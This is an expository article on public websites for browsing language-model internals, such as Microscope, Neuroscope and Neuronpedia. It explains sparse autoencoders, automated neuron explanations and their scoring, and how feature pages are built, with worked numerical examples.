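# Public platforms for browsing the internal features of language models, and the limits of sharing such results

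## What a feature is and what it takes to produce one

A language model is a large network of simple arithmetic operations that predicts text one piece at a time. Its developers can look up every number in it, but they mostly cannot explain why those numbers produce the model's behaviour. The field of interpretability tries to explain this by studying what happens inside the model. Since 2020, some of its results have appeared on public websites, where a visitor can choose one component of a model, read texts that activate it, see a short description of it and, on some sites, test it on new text. Neuronpedia is the best documented of these sites. Most of what it hosts are features, which are patterns that researchers extract from a model with a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

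The sites exist largely because extracting features takes a lot of resources. What a feature is determines how many resources are needed and which of them a website's visitors can do without.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The length of the list that passes from layer to layer is the model's width. The smallest model that the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind described in *Gemma 2* (2024) has a width of 2,304. A neuron is one computing unit of the network and produces one number in a list of activations. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one recognisable thing.

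A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The paper also cites a neuron in an older image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

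The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mix of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that these directions are almost but not quite at right angles, so activity along one interferes slightly with others. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for superposition to benefit a network, the features must be rare and the network must be able to tolerate some interference. If two features hardly ever occur together, it matters little that their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks. They expected it to occur in real models too, but were much less sure that the particular geometry they had seen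 would carry over.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a single neuron responds to several different things. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Responding to two situations therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. This was one reason they stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one thing and instead analyzed models that had already been trained.

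### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which describes a large set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, they are:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, where n is usually the model's width. W_enc is a table of M rows and n columns, with M much larger than n, and b_enc is a list of M constants. σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive values too. The output f(x) is a list of M strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder table W_dec has n rows and M columns, and column i is a direction, d_i. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds these together with the constants b_dec to get x̂,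 the SAE's reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts both tables, and the constants, to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second counts the non-zero strengths in f(x), and the researcher chooses the number λ, which sets the penalty for each active feature. Without the second term, the SAE could use thousands of directions at once, and the researcher would learn nothing from them.

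Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU for σ (negative numbers become zero, positive ones stay) and penalised the sum of the strengths, which is called the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a constraint, keeping only the K largest strengths. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θ and sets strengths below it to zero. Both TopK and JumpReLU make it easier to decide whether a feature is present without distorting the estimate of its strength. For the successor set, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) mostly replaced the simple count of active features with a penalty on the squared distance between that count and a target.

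A feature is one direction d_i together with its strength on each token. Lieberum and colleagues call this a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself may be using. The distinction is useful because the list of directions comes from one training run on one part of one model, and the researcher chooses its length M. Bricken and colleagues extracted lists of 512 to 131,072 features from the same 512 neurons. In longer lists, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Whether any of these lists matches the model's own concepts is an open question, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on it.

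### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the model keeps track of four things.

| Feature | Direction: neuron 1 | Direction: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cooking | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Computer code | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Legal citations | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Neuron 1 activates on French text and legal citations, and neuron 2 activates on French text and text about cooking, so neither is useful alone as a detector.

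Suppose an SAE has these four directions as the columns of its decoder and the rows of its encoder, with all constants at zero and ReLU for σ. A token of French with strength 5 gives the activation x = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The encoder multiplies x by each direction, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for French, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0 for cooking, −5 for code and 0 for legal citations. ReLU turns the −5 into 0, so only French is active, at 5, and the decoder returns exactly (3, 4).

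A French recipe, with both features at 5, gives x = (3, 4) + (−4, 3) = (−1, 7). The encoder computes 5, 5, −5 and −5, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only French and cooking. The SAE has thus recovered the values of four features from two numbers. This fails for a French comment in computer code, because the French and code directions are opposite and partly cancel. With French at 5 and code at 2, the activation is (1.8, 2.4), and the SAE outputs 3 for French and 0 for code. Such errors do little harm if the two features rarely occur together.

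A threshold can lower the loss by switching off faint features. Take a slightly noisy activation, (3.1, 4.0), and let λ be 0.1. With ReLU alone, the French feature is at 5.06 and the legal citations feature is at 0.08. The reconstruction is perfect but two features are active, so the loss is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 switches off the legal feature, which raises the error to 0.0064 but cuts the penalty to 0.1, for a total of 0.1064. Training therefore favours the threshold. But if λ is above about 26, the loss is lowest when French is switched off too and nothing is reconstructed. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, which is why Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs of differing sparsity for each place in the model.

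The names in the table were made up for this example. A real SAE produces a few thousand or a few million directions without names.

### Steering, transcoders and open-weight models

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or removing it, while the model runs. In the example, adding 5 times the cooking direction to the plain French activation (3, 4) gives (−1, 7), the same activation a French recipe would have produced, and the later layers use this new activation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the newer set, illustrates steering with a "pirate" set of features. The unmodified model answers that as a language model it has no personal preferences, while the steered model says it loves plundering for treasure. Steering can also help check a feature's description, since strengthening a feature that really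 has to do with pirates should make the output more pirate-like.

A transcoder is built like an SAE but has a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, that turns one list of numbers into another. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output from sparse features, so it stands in for a step of the computation, while an SAE describes the model's state at one point. McDougall and colleagues explain that if a researcher holds fixed how the model passes information between tokens, the direct connection from one transcoder feature to another becomes linear, so the researcher can trace influences and add them up. They trained both plain transcoders and skip transcoders, which have an extra term W_skip x for the linear part of the MLP.

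All of this requires access to the activations, and so to the model. An open-weight model, such as Gemma, is one whose parameters anyone can download, in some cases after accepting a licence. Lieberum and colleagues complain that much of the earlier SAE work on larger models used proprietary ones, which left outsiders little to build on.

### The cost of producing features

Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in its two tables of weights, each with one entry for every pairing of a feature with a position in the activation, for a total of about 2 × n × M. The table below gives this count for a small and a large case, each covering a single layer. The width of Gemma 3 27B comes from the architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), and 262,144 features is the larger of the two sizes that McDougall and colleagues trained at every layer of that model.

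| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Width (n) | 2,304 | 5,376 |
| Features (M) | 16,384 | 262,144 |
| Parameters (2 × n × M) | 75 million | 2.8 billion |
| Memory for parameters at 32 bits | 0.3 GB | 11 GB |
| Memory during training, roughly | 1.2 GB | 45 GB |
| Training activations, if stored | 37 TB | 172 TB |

The training row is based on four numbers per parameter because Adam, the usual optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages alongside each parameter. The last row assumes four bytes per number and the schedule of the first Gemma Scope, which trained the smallest SAEs on 4 billion tokens and those with 262,144 features on 8 billion.

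The small SAE would fit in the memory of an ordinary gaming card. Getting the training data is harder, because each example is a list of thousands of numbers, the model's activations, that someone has to produce by running the language model. Anyone who discards the activations after use must run the model over the whole text again to train another SAE. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. But training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from stored activations requires reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep the chips in use.

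Still, a well-equipped university group could train one SAE. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE of about 131,000 features, on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. But following a computation through a model requires features at every layer, usually at several points within each, and most people cannot train that many SAEs. Placing one SAE of the larger size after each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B would take about 175 billion parameters in total, over six times as many as the model has.

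For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting all the sparsity variants. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of that set, compares the storage to a million copies of English Wikipedia. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and training over 1 trillion parameters. The parameter count of a transcoder that spans layers grows with the square of the number of layers, so McDougall and colleagues trained such transcoders across all layers only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

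Money does not solve every problem either. Bricken and colleagues found that some features went dead during training and had to reset them periodically. They also looked for a single measure of an SAE's quality and did not find one. Two years later, McDougall and colleagues still saw no consensus on such a measure, so in practice somebody has to look at the features.

### Four things a platform can supply

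Someone who cannot do all this may need any of four things from a website, and they are quite separate.

The most basic resource to share is the trained weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A researcher who can already run the model can use them to compute feature strengths on any text without training an SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which studies what further training changes inside a model, uses Gemma Scope 2 in this way.

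A feature's weights are just thousands of numbers. To learn what the feature responds to, one needs stored example activations, which are texts on which the feature was active, with its strength on every token. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the first Gemma Scope, for example, one feature is active on parts of "hot cakes", "rich like Croesus" and "hit the nail on the head", so a reader can guess that it has to do with idioms. Collecting such examples means running the model and the SAE over a large body of text. McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 51 million tokens, just to measure how often features fire.

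Guessing what a feature responds to takes time, and the first Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features. At a minute each, one person would need 57 years of nonstop work. People therefore want explanations, which are short descriptions of what each feature responds to, so that they can search for features by topic. Language models now write most explanations, and an explanation can be wrong even when the examples beneath it are right.

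The last requirement is a running model, which lets a visitor try a new sentence or steer with a feature. Stored examples cannot replace it, because they cover only texts chosen beforehand. Gemma 3 27B takes up about 54 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter before any SAE is loaded, more than a personal computer usually has to spare. The other three requirements are files, so only the running model costs the host money each time somebody uses it.

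## Neuron catalogues and the first machine-written explanations, 2020 to 2023

The first public catalogues covered neurons because researchers did not yet have features to catalogue. In April 2020 OpenAI opened Microscope, a website with pictures of what the neurons in image-recognition models respond to. OpenAI's announcement, *Microscope*, gives the number of models as eight in one sentence and nine in another. According to InfoQ (2020), a news site for software developers, the pictures are dataset images that strongly activate a neuron, plots of its response to families of artificial images, and feature visualizations, which software generates to activate the neuron as much as possible.

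Researchers could already make these pictures with free software, but this was tedious, and covering whole models could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds and gave each neuron its own web address. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who believes that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image model, detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from another layer. With links to the three neurons, a colleague can check or dispute the claim without having to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 it is about. OpenAI later added CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) studies.

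OpenAI had computed all the pictures in advance, so visitors could not try their own images or change a neuron's activation to see the effect on the output.

Neuroscope, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda built in 2022, served the same purpose for language models. Each neuron had a page showing the 20 texts that activated it most. Each text was 1,024 tokens long and came from web pages, computer code or other data similar to the model's training data. One neuron in a one-layer model, for example, activates on the word "the" after "love", in what seem to be comments on craft blogs. To find out whether it also responds to "the" after "adore", a visitor had to load the model into a separate tool and type in some sentences. The pages also did not show a neuron's weaker activations, so a polysemantic neuron could appear to have a single meaning.

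### How GPT-4 explained GPT-2

Pictures are quick to look at, but 20 long texts take a while to read, and a large language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the reading to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The model they wanted to explain was GPT-2 XL, an older open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, for a total of 307,200. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who tried to improve the method, describe how it works:

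1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data, and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, pick the five excerpts with the highest activations. Show them to GPT-4 with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only this description to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of texts that the first copy did not see.
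4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that the simulator's predictions are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score of 0 means the two are unrelated.

Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so random excerpts may contain little or nothing for the simulator to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored explanations both on five random excerpts alone and on a mix of five random excerpts and five on which the neuron was highly active. The mix gives steadier scores but favours explanations that describe only a neuron's strongest activations.

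### A five-token example

In an invented example, a neuron responds to amounts of money, and GPT-4 describes it as "words about money". On the test text "She paid ninety dollars yesterday", the real activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, average 3, and the predicted ones average 4.

| Token | Real | Predicted | Real − 3 | Predicted − 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 12 |
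| paid | 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| ninety | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dollars | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 12 |

The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of (the sum of the squared differences in the fourth column × the same sum for the fifth). The products add up to 62 and both sums of squares are 72, so the score is 62 / 72, or about 0.86. If the description were "amounts of money" and the simulator predicted 0, 0, 5, 10 and 0, the score would be 0.99.

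Halving all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation only measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The choice of text matters much more. The description "words about money" would score a perfect 1 on "ninety dollars yesterday", because the text doesn't include "paid", the word that would show the description is wrong. Ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, so many words that could reveal a mistake will be missing.

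### Checking the score

An explanation could predict a neuron's activations well and still miss what matters to the rest of the model. To check for this, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the output of GPT-2 XL changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give the formula:

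ablation score = 1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the model's normal next-token probabilities on a text x, s(x) is the predicted activations of neuron n, and μ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over texts. The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as using μ every time. This test took too much compute to run on everything, but its results agreed well enough with the correlations that Bills and colleagues relied mostly on the correlations.

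They also worried that one copy of GPT-4 might write descriptions that another copy could use but a person could not understand. To check, they asked people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

### The scores and the weaknesses

Most scores were poor. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, counts over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, only 0.6% of the total. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list of numbers that the other can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

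Scores were lower in later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that they dropped sharply for larger models, which are the ones people most want to understand. Even explanations with high scores were unreliable. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best explanations on new sentences, the neurons were active on only 64% of the phrases that fitted the description.

OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses in the method. Some neurons may do things too complicated for a short description, or respond to concepts people have no word for. The method also relates a neuron only to the input text and ignores its effect on later layers. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. Since the explanations describe correlations, they may fail on unfamiliar kinds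 of text. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and the method needed a lot of computing power.

OpenAI also found that GPT-4 explained neurons worse than people did, although human explanations scored low too. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation helped. Lee and colleagues tried simply listing the most active tokens below each excerpt, which cut the length of the prompt by more than half. This improved the explanations from the weaker GPT-3.5 but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

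Lee and colleagues also found that an explanation can look much better than it scores. Five of them rated explanations of relatively well-explained neurons from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' activations. GPT-4's explanations in OpenAI's original format averaged 4.4. But on a sample of neurons chosen in the same way, GPT-4's explanations scored only 0.23 on average, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The simulator may account for some of that gap. Still, reading a few example texts and agreeing with the label beneath them is a weak check of the label.

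OpenAI put the explanations online in a neuron viewer and released the data behind it. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the files for each neuron contain the texts that activated it most, samples from several ranges of activation, texts chosen fully at random, scored explanations and the neurons most strongly connected to it. In July 2023 OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 Small, made with a slightly different method, so their scores are not comparable with those for GPT-2 XL. At the end of August, when other people were already building on the data, it disclosed that a bug had caused it to run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different formula from the original. For GPT-2 Small, the median error in the activations was only 0.009, but about one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

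### Neuronpedia as a game

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and combined OpenAI's data and code with data from Neuroscope. Unlike Neuroscope, it let visitors test a neuron on their own text.

It soon became a game as well. Players saw the texts that most activated a neuron and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one, which the site scored with OpenAI's method. Lin hoped to use the results to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Each score cost about 24 cents, which he at first paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day, later raised to ten. At that price, scoring one explanation for each of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons would have cost almost $9,000. The game grew to include pixel art, leaderboards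 and a shop.

Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. That is about the share we would expect if people and GPT-4 were equally good at explaining neurons. The players also had the advantage of being able to see existing explanations before writing their own, skip neurons that made no sense to them, and resubmit. Still, the result shows that ordinary visitors could often improve on GPT-4's explanations as measured by the score, which fits OpenAI's finding that people did better.

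It does not show that the winning explanations were more accurate. If a neuron is active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "cat" after a colour, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. In comments on Neuronpedia, one user complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought that the top explanation had won by being too general. To win, players had to write explanations that scored well with the simulator, which were not always the best descriptions of the neuron.

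Some of these explanations were still online in 2026. Neuronpedia's page for neuron 387 in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small has four. One is about sports scores, team names and the phrase "is a", another is about numbers in sports, a third is about numbers smaller than the one before, and the last is about phrases used to say what something is. None is shown with a score. More than one explanation may well be right, and a visitor would have to test the neuron to find out.

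Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024, at the suggestion of the researcher Joseph Bloom. Lin explains that the game served only one part of one research question, and that he wanted the site to be useful to more researchers. A game was also unlikely to produce enough explanations. Ten thousand is a lot for a game, but would cover only one in 3,000 of the features Google DeepMind released later that year in the first Gemma Scope.

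### From neurons to features

When Neuronpedia opened, several early users told Lin that neurons were the wrong thing to explain because so many of them are polysemantic. OpenAI's results suggested the same. In an experiment on layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues started from random directions in the space of activations and repeatedly adjusted each one to raise its explanation's score. The resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased in their favor because the procedure selected them for high scores, but it shows that the layer contained directions much easier to describe than its neurons.

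SAEs find directions without using explanation scores, so scoring their features is a fairer test. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied OpenAI's method to SAE features, with GPT-4 as the explainer. It used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because scoring requires the probabilities the simulator assigns to its predictions, which OpenAI's public service did not provide for GPT-4. Neuronpedia added about 3,000 usable SAE features while it was still a game.

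In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a feature browser with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its layout was much like that of the neuron catalogues, with features in place of neurons. For each feature, readers could see the texts on which it was most active, samples from weaker ranges of activation, the tokens it made more or less likely, and a description written by Anthropic's model Claude. The weaker samples were an improvement on Neuroscope, because a feature that looks clear in its top texts may respond to something else when only slightly active. But the browser covered only a one-layer model, and readers could not test the features on their own text.

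## Hosted SAE features from 2024 and how a feature page is built and used

After the game closed, Neuronpedia became a host for SAE features. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, argued that making pages for all the features, storing them and explaining them took enough engineering work to slow or stop research, even for a model as small as GPT-2 Small. They offered to do that work for anyone who had trained an SAE. The first SAEs on the new site were Bloom's and had about 300,000 features from across GPT-2 Small. Visitors could test these features on their own text.

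At first Lin and Bloom loaded each new SAE by hand, which they expected to take a week or two. By 2026 scripts automated most of the process.

### From an author's files to a public page

The project's documentation, in a copy that Ecosyste.ms made in April 2026, explains the process using a set of SAEs that David Chanin trained on Gemma 2 2B. These are Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the feature list must also work on its own. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, of which about 40 are active on an average token.

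The author first uploads the weights to Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data, and then adds an entry to the registry of SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading SAEs. The registry is a text file, and each entry lists the model, the place in the model where the SAE reads activations, the location of the weights, the average number of active features per token and the address that the pages will have on Neuronpedia.

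The entry lets a program fetch the SAE by name, so it is useful even to people who never visit Neuronpedia. According to Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation, one short command downloads the weights. The functions "encode" and "decode" then run the SAE's two halves. SAEs trained with SAELens load from Hugging Face even without an entry, while those trained with other software may need a custom loader.

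The next step is to collect example texts with SAEDashboard, an extension of Callum McDougall's SAE-vis (Decode Research, 2024). McDougall built SAE-vis to make pages like Anthropic's. The *sae-vis announcement post* describes two kinds of page, both of which Neuronpedia offers: one about a single feature and one that ranks the features active on a single text.

The documented run uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from a version of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other text. For each token, SAEDashboard takes the activation after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and passes it through the SAE's encoder. A full table with a row for every token and a column for every feature would have about 100 billion entries and take up some 400 GB. SAEDashboard processes 128 features at a time, so it never has to hold the whole table at once. A run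 takes between half an hour and a few hours, depending on the hardware and the size of the model.

Another script converts the output to Neuronpedia's format. The files then go into the site's shared storage. In April 2026, outside authors still had to contact Neuronpedia to get their files added. The last step, importing the files into the database, gives each feature its own page.

Automated interpretation needs example texts for a language model to read. On many pages for the first Gemma Scope, GPT-4o mini wrote the explanations using OpenAI's 2023 method, which Lin adapted to newer models, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. A later method, described in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, gives the explaining model much less to read. It provides 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token where the activation peaked, and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most.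 A third method, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives fewer instructions and examples and relies more on the explaining model's ability.

The explaining model can matter as much as the method. With the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". The example text listed with both labels is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so the first label seems to come from a piece of a word and the second from the subject of the sentence. For a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, however, two models gave the same label, "consciousness".

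### What is on the page

One Neuronpedia page from Chanin's set has the explanation "references to API endpoints". An API lets programs request data from a server, and an endpoint is the address for one kind of request. The rest of the page helps a visitor decide whether to believe the explanation.

The **top example texts** are the passages from the sample in which the feature was most active, with its strength shown on each token. They are the most direct evidence on the page because they record what the SAE computed on real text, but they show only the feature's strongest activations.

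Neuronpedia calls a feature's firing rate its activation density, which is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature's strength was above zero. The API feature has a density of 0.003%, or about 94 tokens if the sample had the documented size. With 40 of about 32,000 features active at a time, the average density in this set is about 0.12%, so the API feature is about 40 times rarer than average. A feature for a narrow topic should have a low density. If a feature with the same label were active on 5% of all tokens, the label would almost certainly be wrong or incomplete.

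**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** A language model ends with a table that has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the final activation by a row gives the token's logit, a raw score that the model then turns into a probability. The same rows can be applied to a feature's direction:

score(t) = u_t · d_i

Here u_t is the row for token t and d_i is the direction of feature i. In the earlier example with two neurons, the French direction was (0.6, 0.8). If the token "le" has the row (1, 1) and "the" has the row (−1, −0.5), the French feature promotes "le" with a score of 1.4 and suppresses "the" with a score of −1. The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. For the API feature, the highest are " endpoint" at 1.25 and " endpoints" at 1.24, followed by more spellings of the same word. The lowest include " DeWitt" and " Spearman", which have no obvious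 connection to the topic or to each other.

This calculation uses no text, so the scores do not depend on the sample. They also leave out what later layers do with the feature, so they can be useless early in the model. Neuronpedia's page for a feature in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B has the explanation "sequences of tabs", but the promoted tokens include an Arabic word, a Portuguese word fragment and "Majefty", an old printed form of "Majesty". Sometimes the suppressed tokens are the informative ones. On another Neuronpedia page, the promoted tokens are mostly unrelated fragments of code and foreign words, while the suppressed tokens include " key", " important", " crucial" and the Dutch and Japanese words for "important".

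**Similar features.** The page can list the features whose directions are closest to this one, measured by cosine similarity:

cos(i, j) = d_i · d_j / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The similarity is 1 if two features point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the earlier example, it is 0 for French and cooking, and −1 for French and computer code. A close neighbour often means that the SAE has split one broad concept into several features, so a researcher who studies only one of them may miss part of the concept.

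Some older pages also compare the feature with single neurons. On Neuronpedia's page for a GPT-2 Small feature that promotes " endpoint", " Gateway" and " API", the activation position that contributes most to the feature's direction accounts for only 0.7% of the total weight, and the feature is spread over hundreds of positions.

According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to the pages, visitors can vote for an explanation of a feature or add their own, so a page can have several. Some explanations also have a score out of 100.

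The **live test** is the only part of the page that can produce new evidence. A visitor types in some text, and a server runs the model and the SAE on it and returns how strongly the feature activates on each token.

The **configuration** lists the SAE's file name and size, the place in the model that it reads, and the number, length and source of the prompts in the sample. The example texts and firing rate shown on the page all depend on it.

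### What the size of the sample does

Feature pages draw on samples of very different sizes. The page with the suppressed word "important" is based on 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, or 2.1 million tokens. The page about tabs uses 36,864 prompts of the same length, or 4.7 million tokens. Neuronpedia's page for a feature from Gemma Scope 2 lists 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, 39 times as many as the documented run.

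A feature that is active on one token in a million would be active an average of 3.1 times in the documented run and 122 times in the Gemma Scope 2 run. If the activations occur independently, the probability of finding none is e^(−m), where m is the average number of activations.

| How often the feature is active | Average count in 3.1 million tokens | Chance of none | Average count in 122 million tokens | Chance of none |
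|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 315 | almost 0 | 12,193 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.1 | 4% | 122 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3 | 73% | 12 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.03 | 97% | 1.2 | 30% |

The smaller sample will therefore usually contain the one-in-a-million feature, but the page will be of little use. OpenAI's method gives the explaining model five excerpts, and there is a 79% chance that the feature is active fewer than five times in the sample. The problem is worse in practice because activations aren't independent. A feature for API endpoints may be active three times in one software manual and nowhere else, in which case the excerpts don't show whether it responds to endpoints, to manuals or to that product.

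Neuronpedia does have pages for features this rare. One, based on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, gives a density of 0.001%, which means the feature fired on about 31 tokens (16 to 47, given the rounding). GPT-4o mini's explanation is "nouns and concepts related to product features and specifications". The promoted tokens don't help check that explanation, since they include a comma, a question mark and " they", all with scores close to zero. A one-in-a-million feature would have a density of 0.0001%, which rounds to 0.000%.

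A bigger sample also has a drawback for common features. Suppose a page shows the 20 strongest examples of a feature that is active on one token in 10,000. In the smaller sample, those 20 are the top 6% of the feature's activations. In the larger one, they are the top 0.16% and probably look more alike and more convincing, but they are weaker evidence of what the feature usually responds to. Showing weaker activations as well, as Anthropic's browser does, helps to avoid this.

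Short prompts can also keep a page from showing when a feature is active. The SAE with the tabs feature was made for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, but its page is based on prompts of 128 tokens. These prompts cannot reveal a feature that becomes active when a name from 500 tokens earlier reappears. Even a large sample can miss a feature if it contains the wrong kind of text. The Gemma Scope 2 page draws on two collections of chatbot conversations, so a feature for parish registers might look dead.

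### One study on a laptop

A researcher with only a laptop wants to know whether Gemma 2 2B has a feature for API endpoints or just one for the word "endpoint".

She starts by searching the explanations for "API endpoints". The search compares meanings as well as words, so a search for "cat" also finds "feline" and "tabby". The site sends her words to an OpenAI model that turns them into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The site then looks for explanations with similar embeddings. Two matching pages are the one from Chanin's set and Neuronpedia's page for feature 2617 in layer 15 of Gemma Scope, which has the explanation "references to API endpoints and documentation". She can limit the search to one release, one model or one SAE, as on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* release page.

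At this point she knows only that a language model twice wrote a description like this. If she had found nothing, she would know even less, because this kind of search never returns features that have no explanation or a bad one.

Her second search runs a sentence through the model instead of searching explanations. She types in "Call the /users endpoint to list all accounts" and chooses a set of SAEs, and the site lists the features that were active, starting with the one that has the highest activation on any token. She can click on "endpoint" to sort by activation on that token alone, or select several tokens to sort by the sum. She can also restrict the list to certain layers. If feature 2617 is near the top, she has confirmed that it is active on this sentence. She may also find features whose explanations don't mention endpoints.

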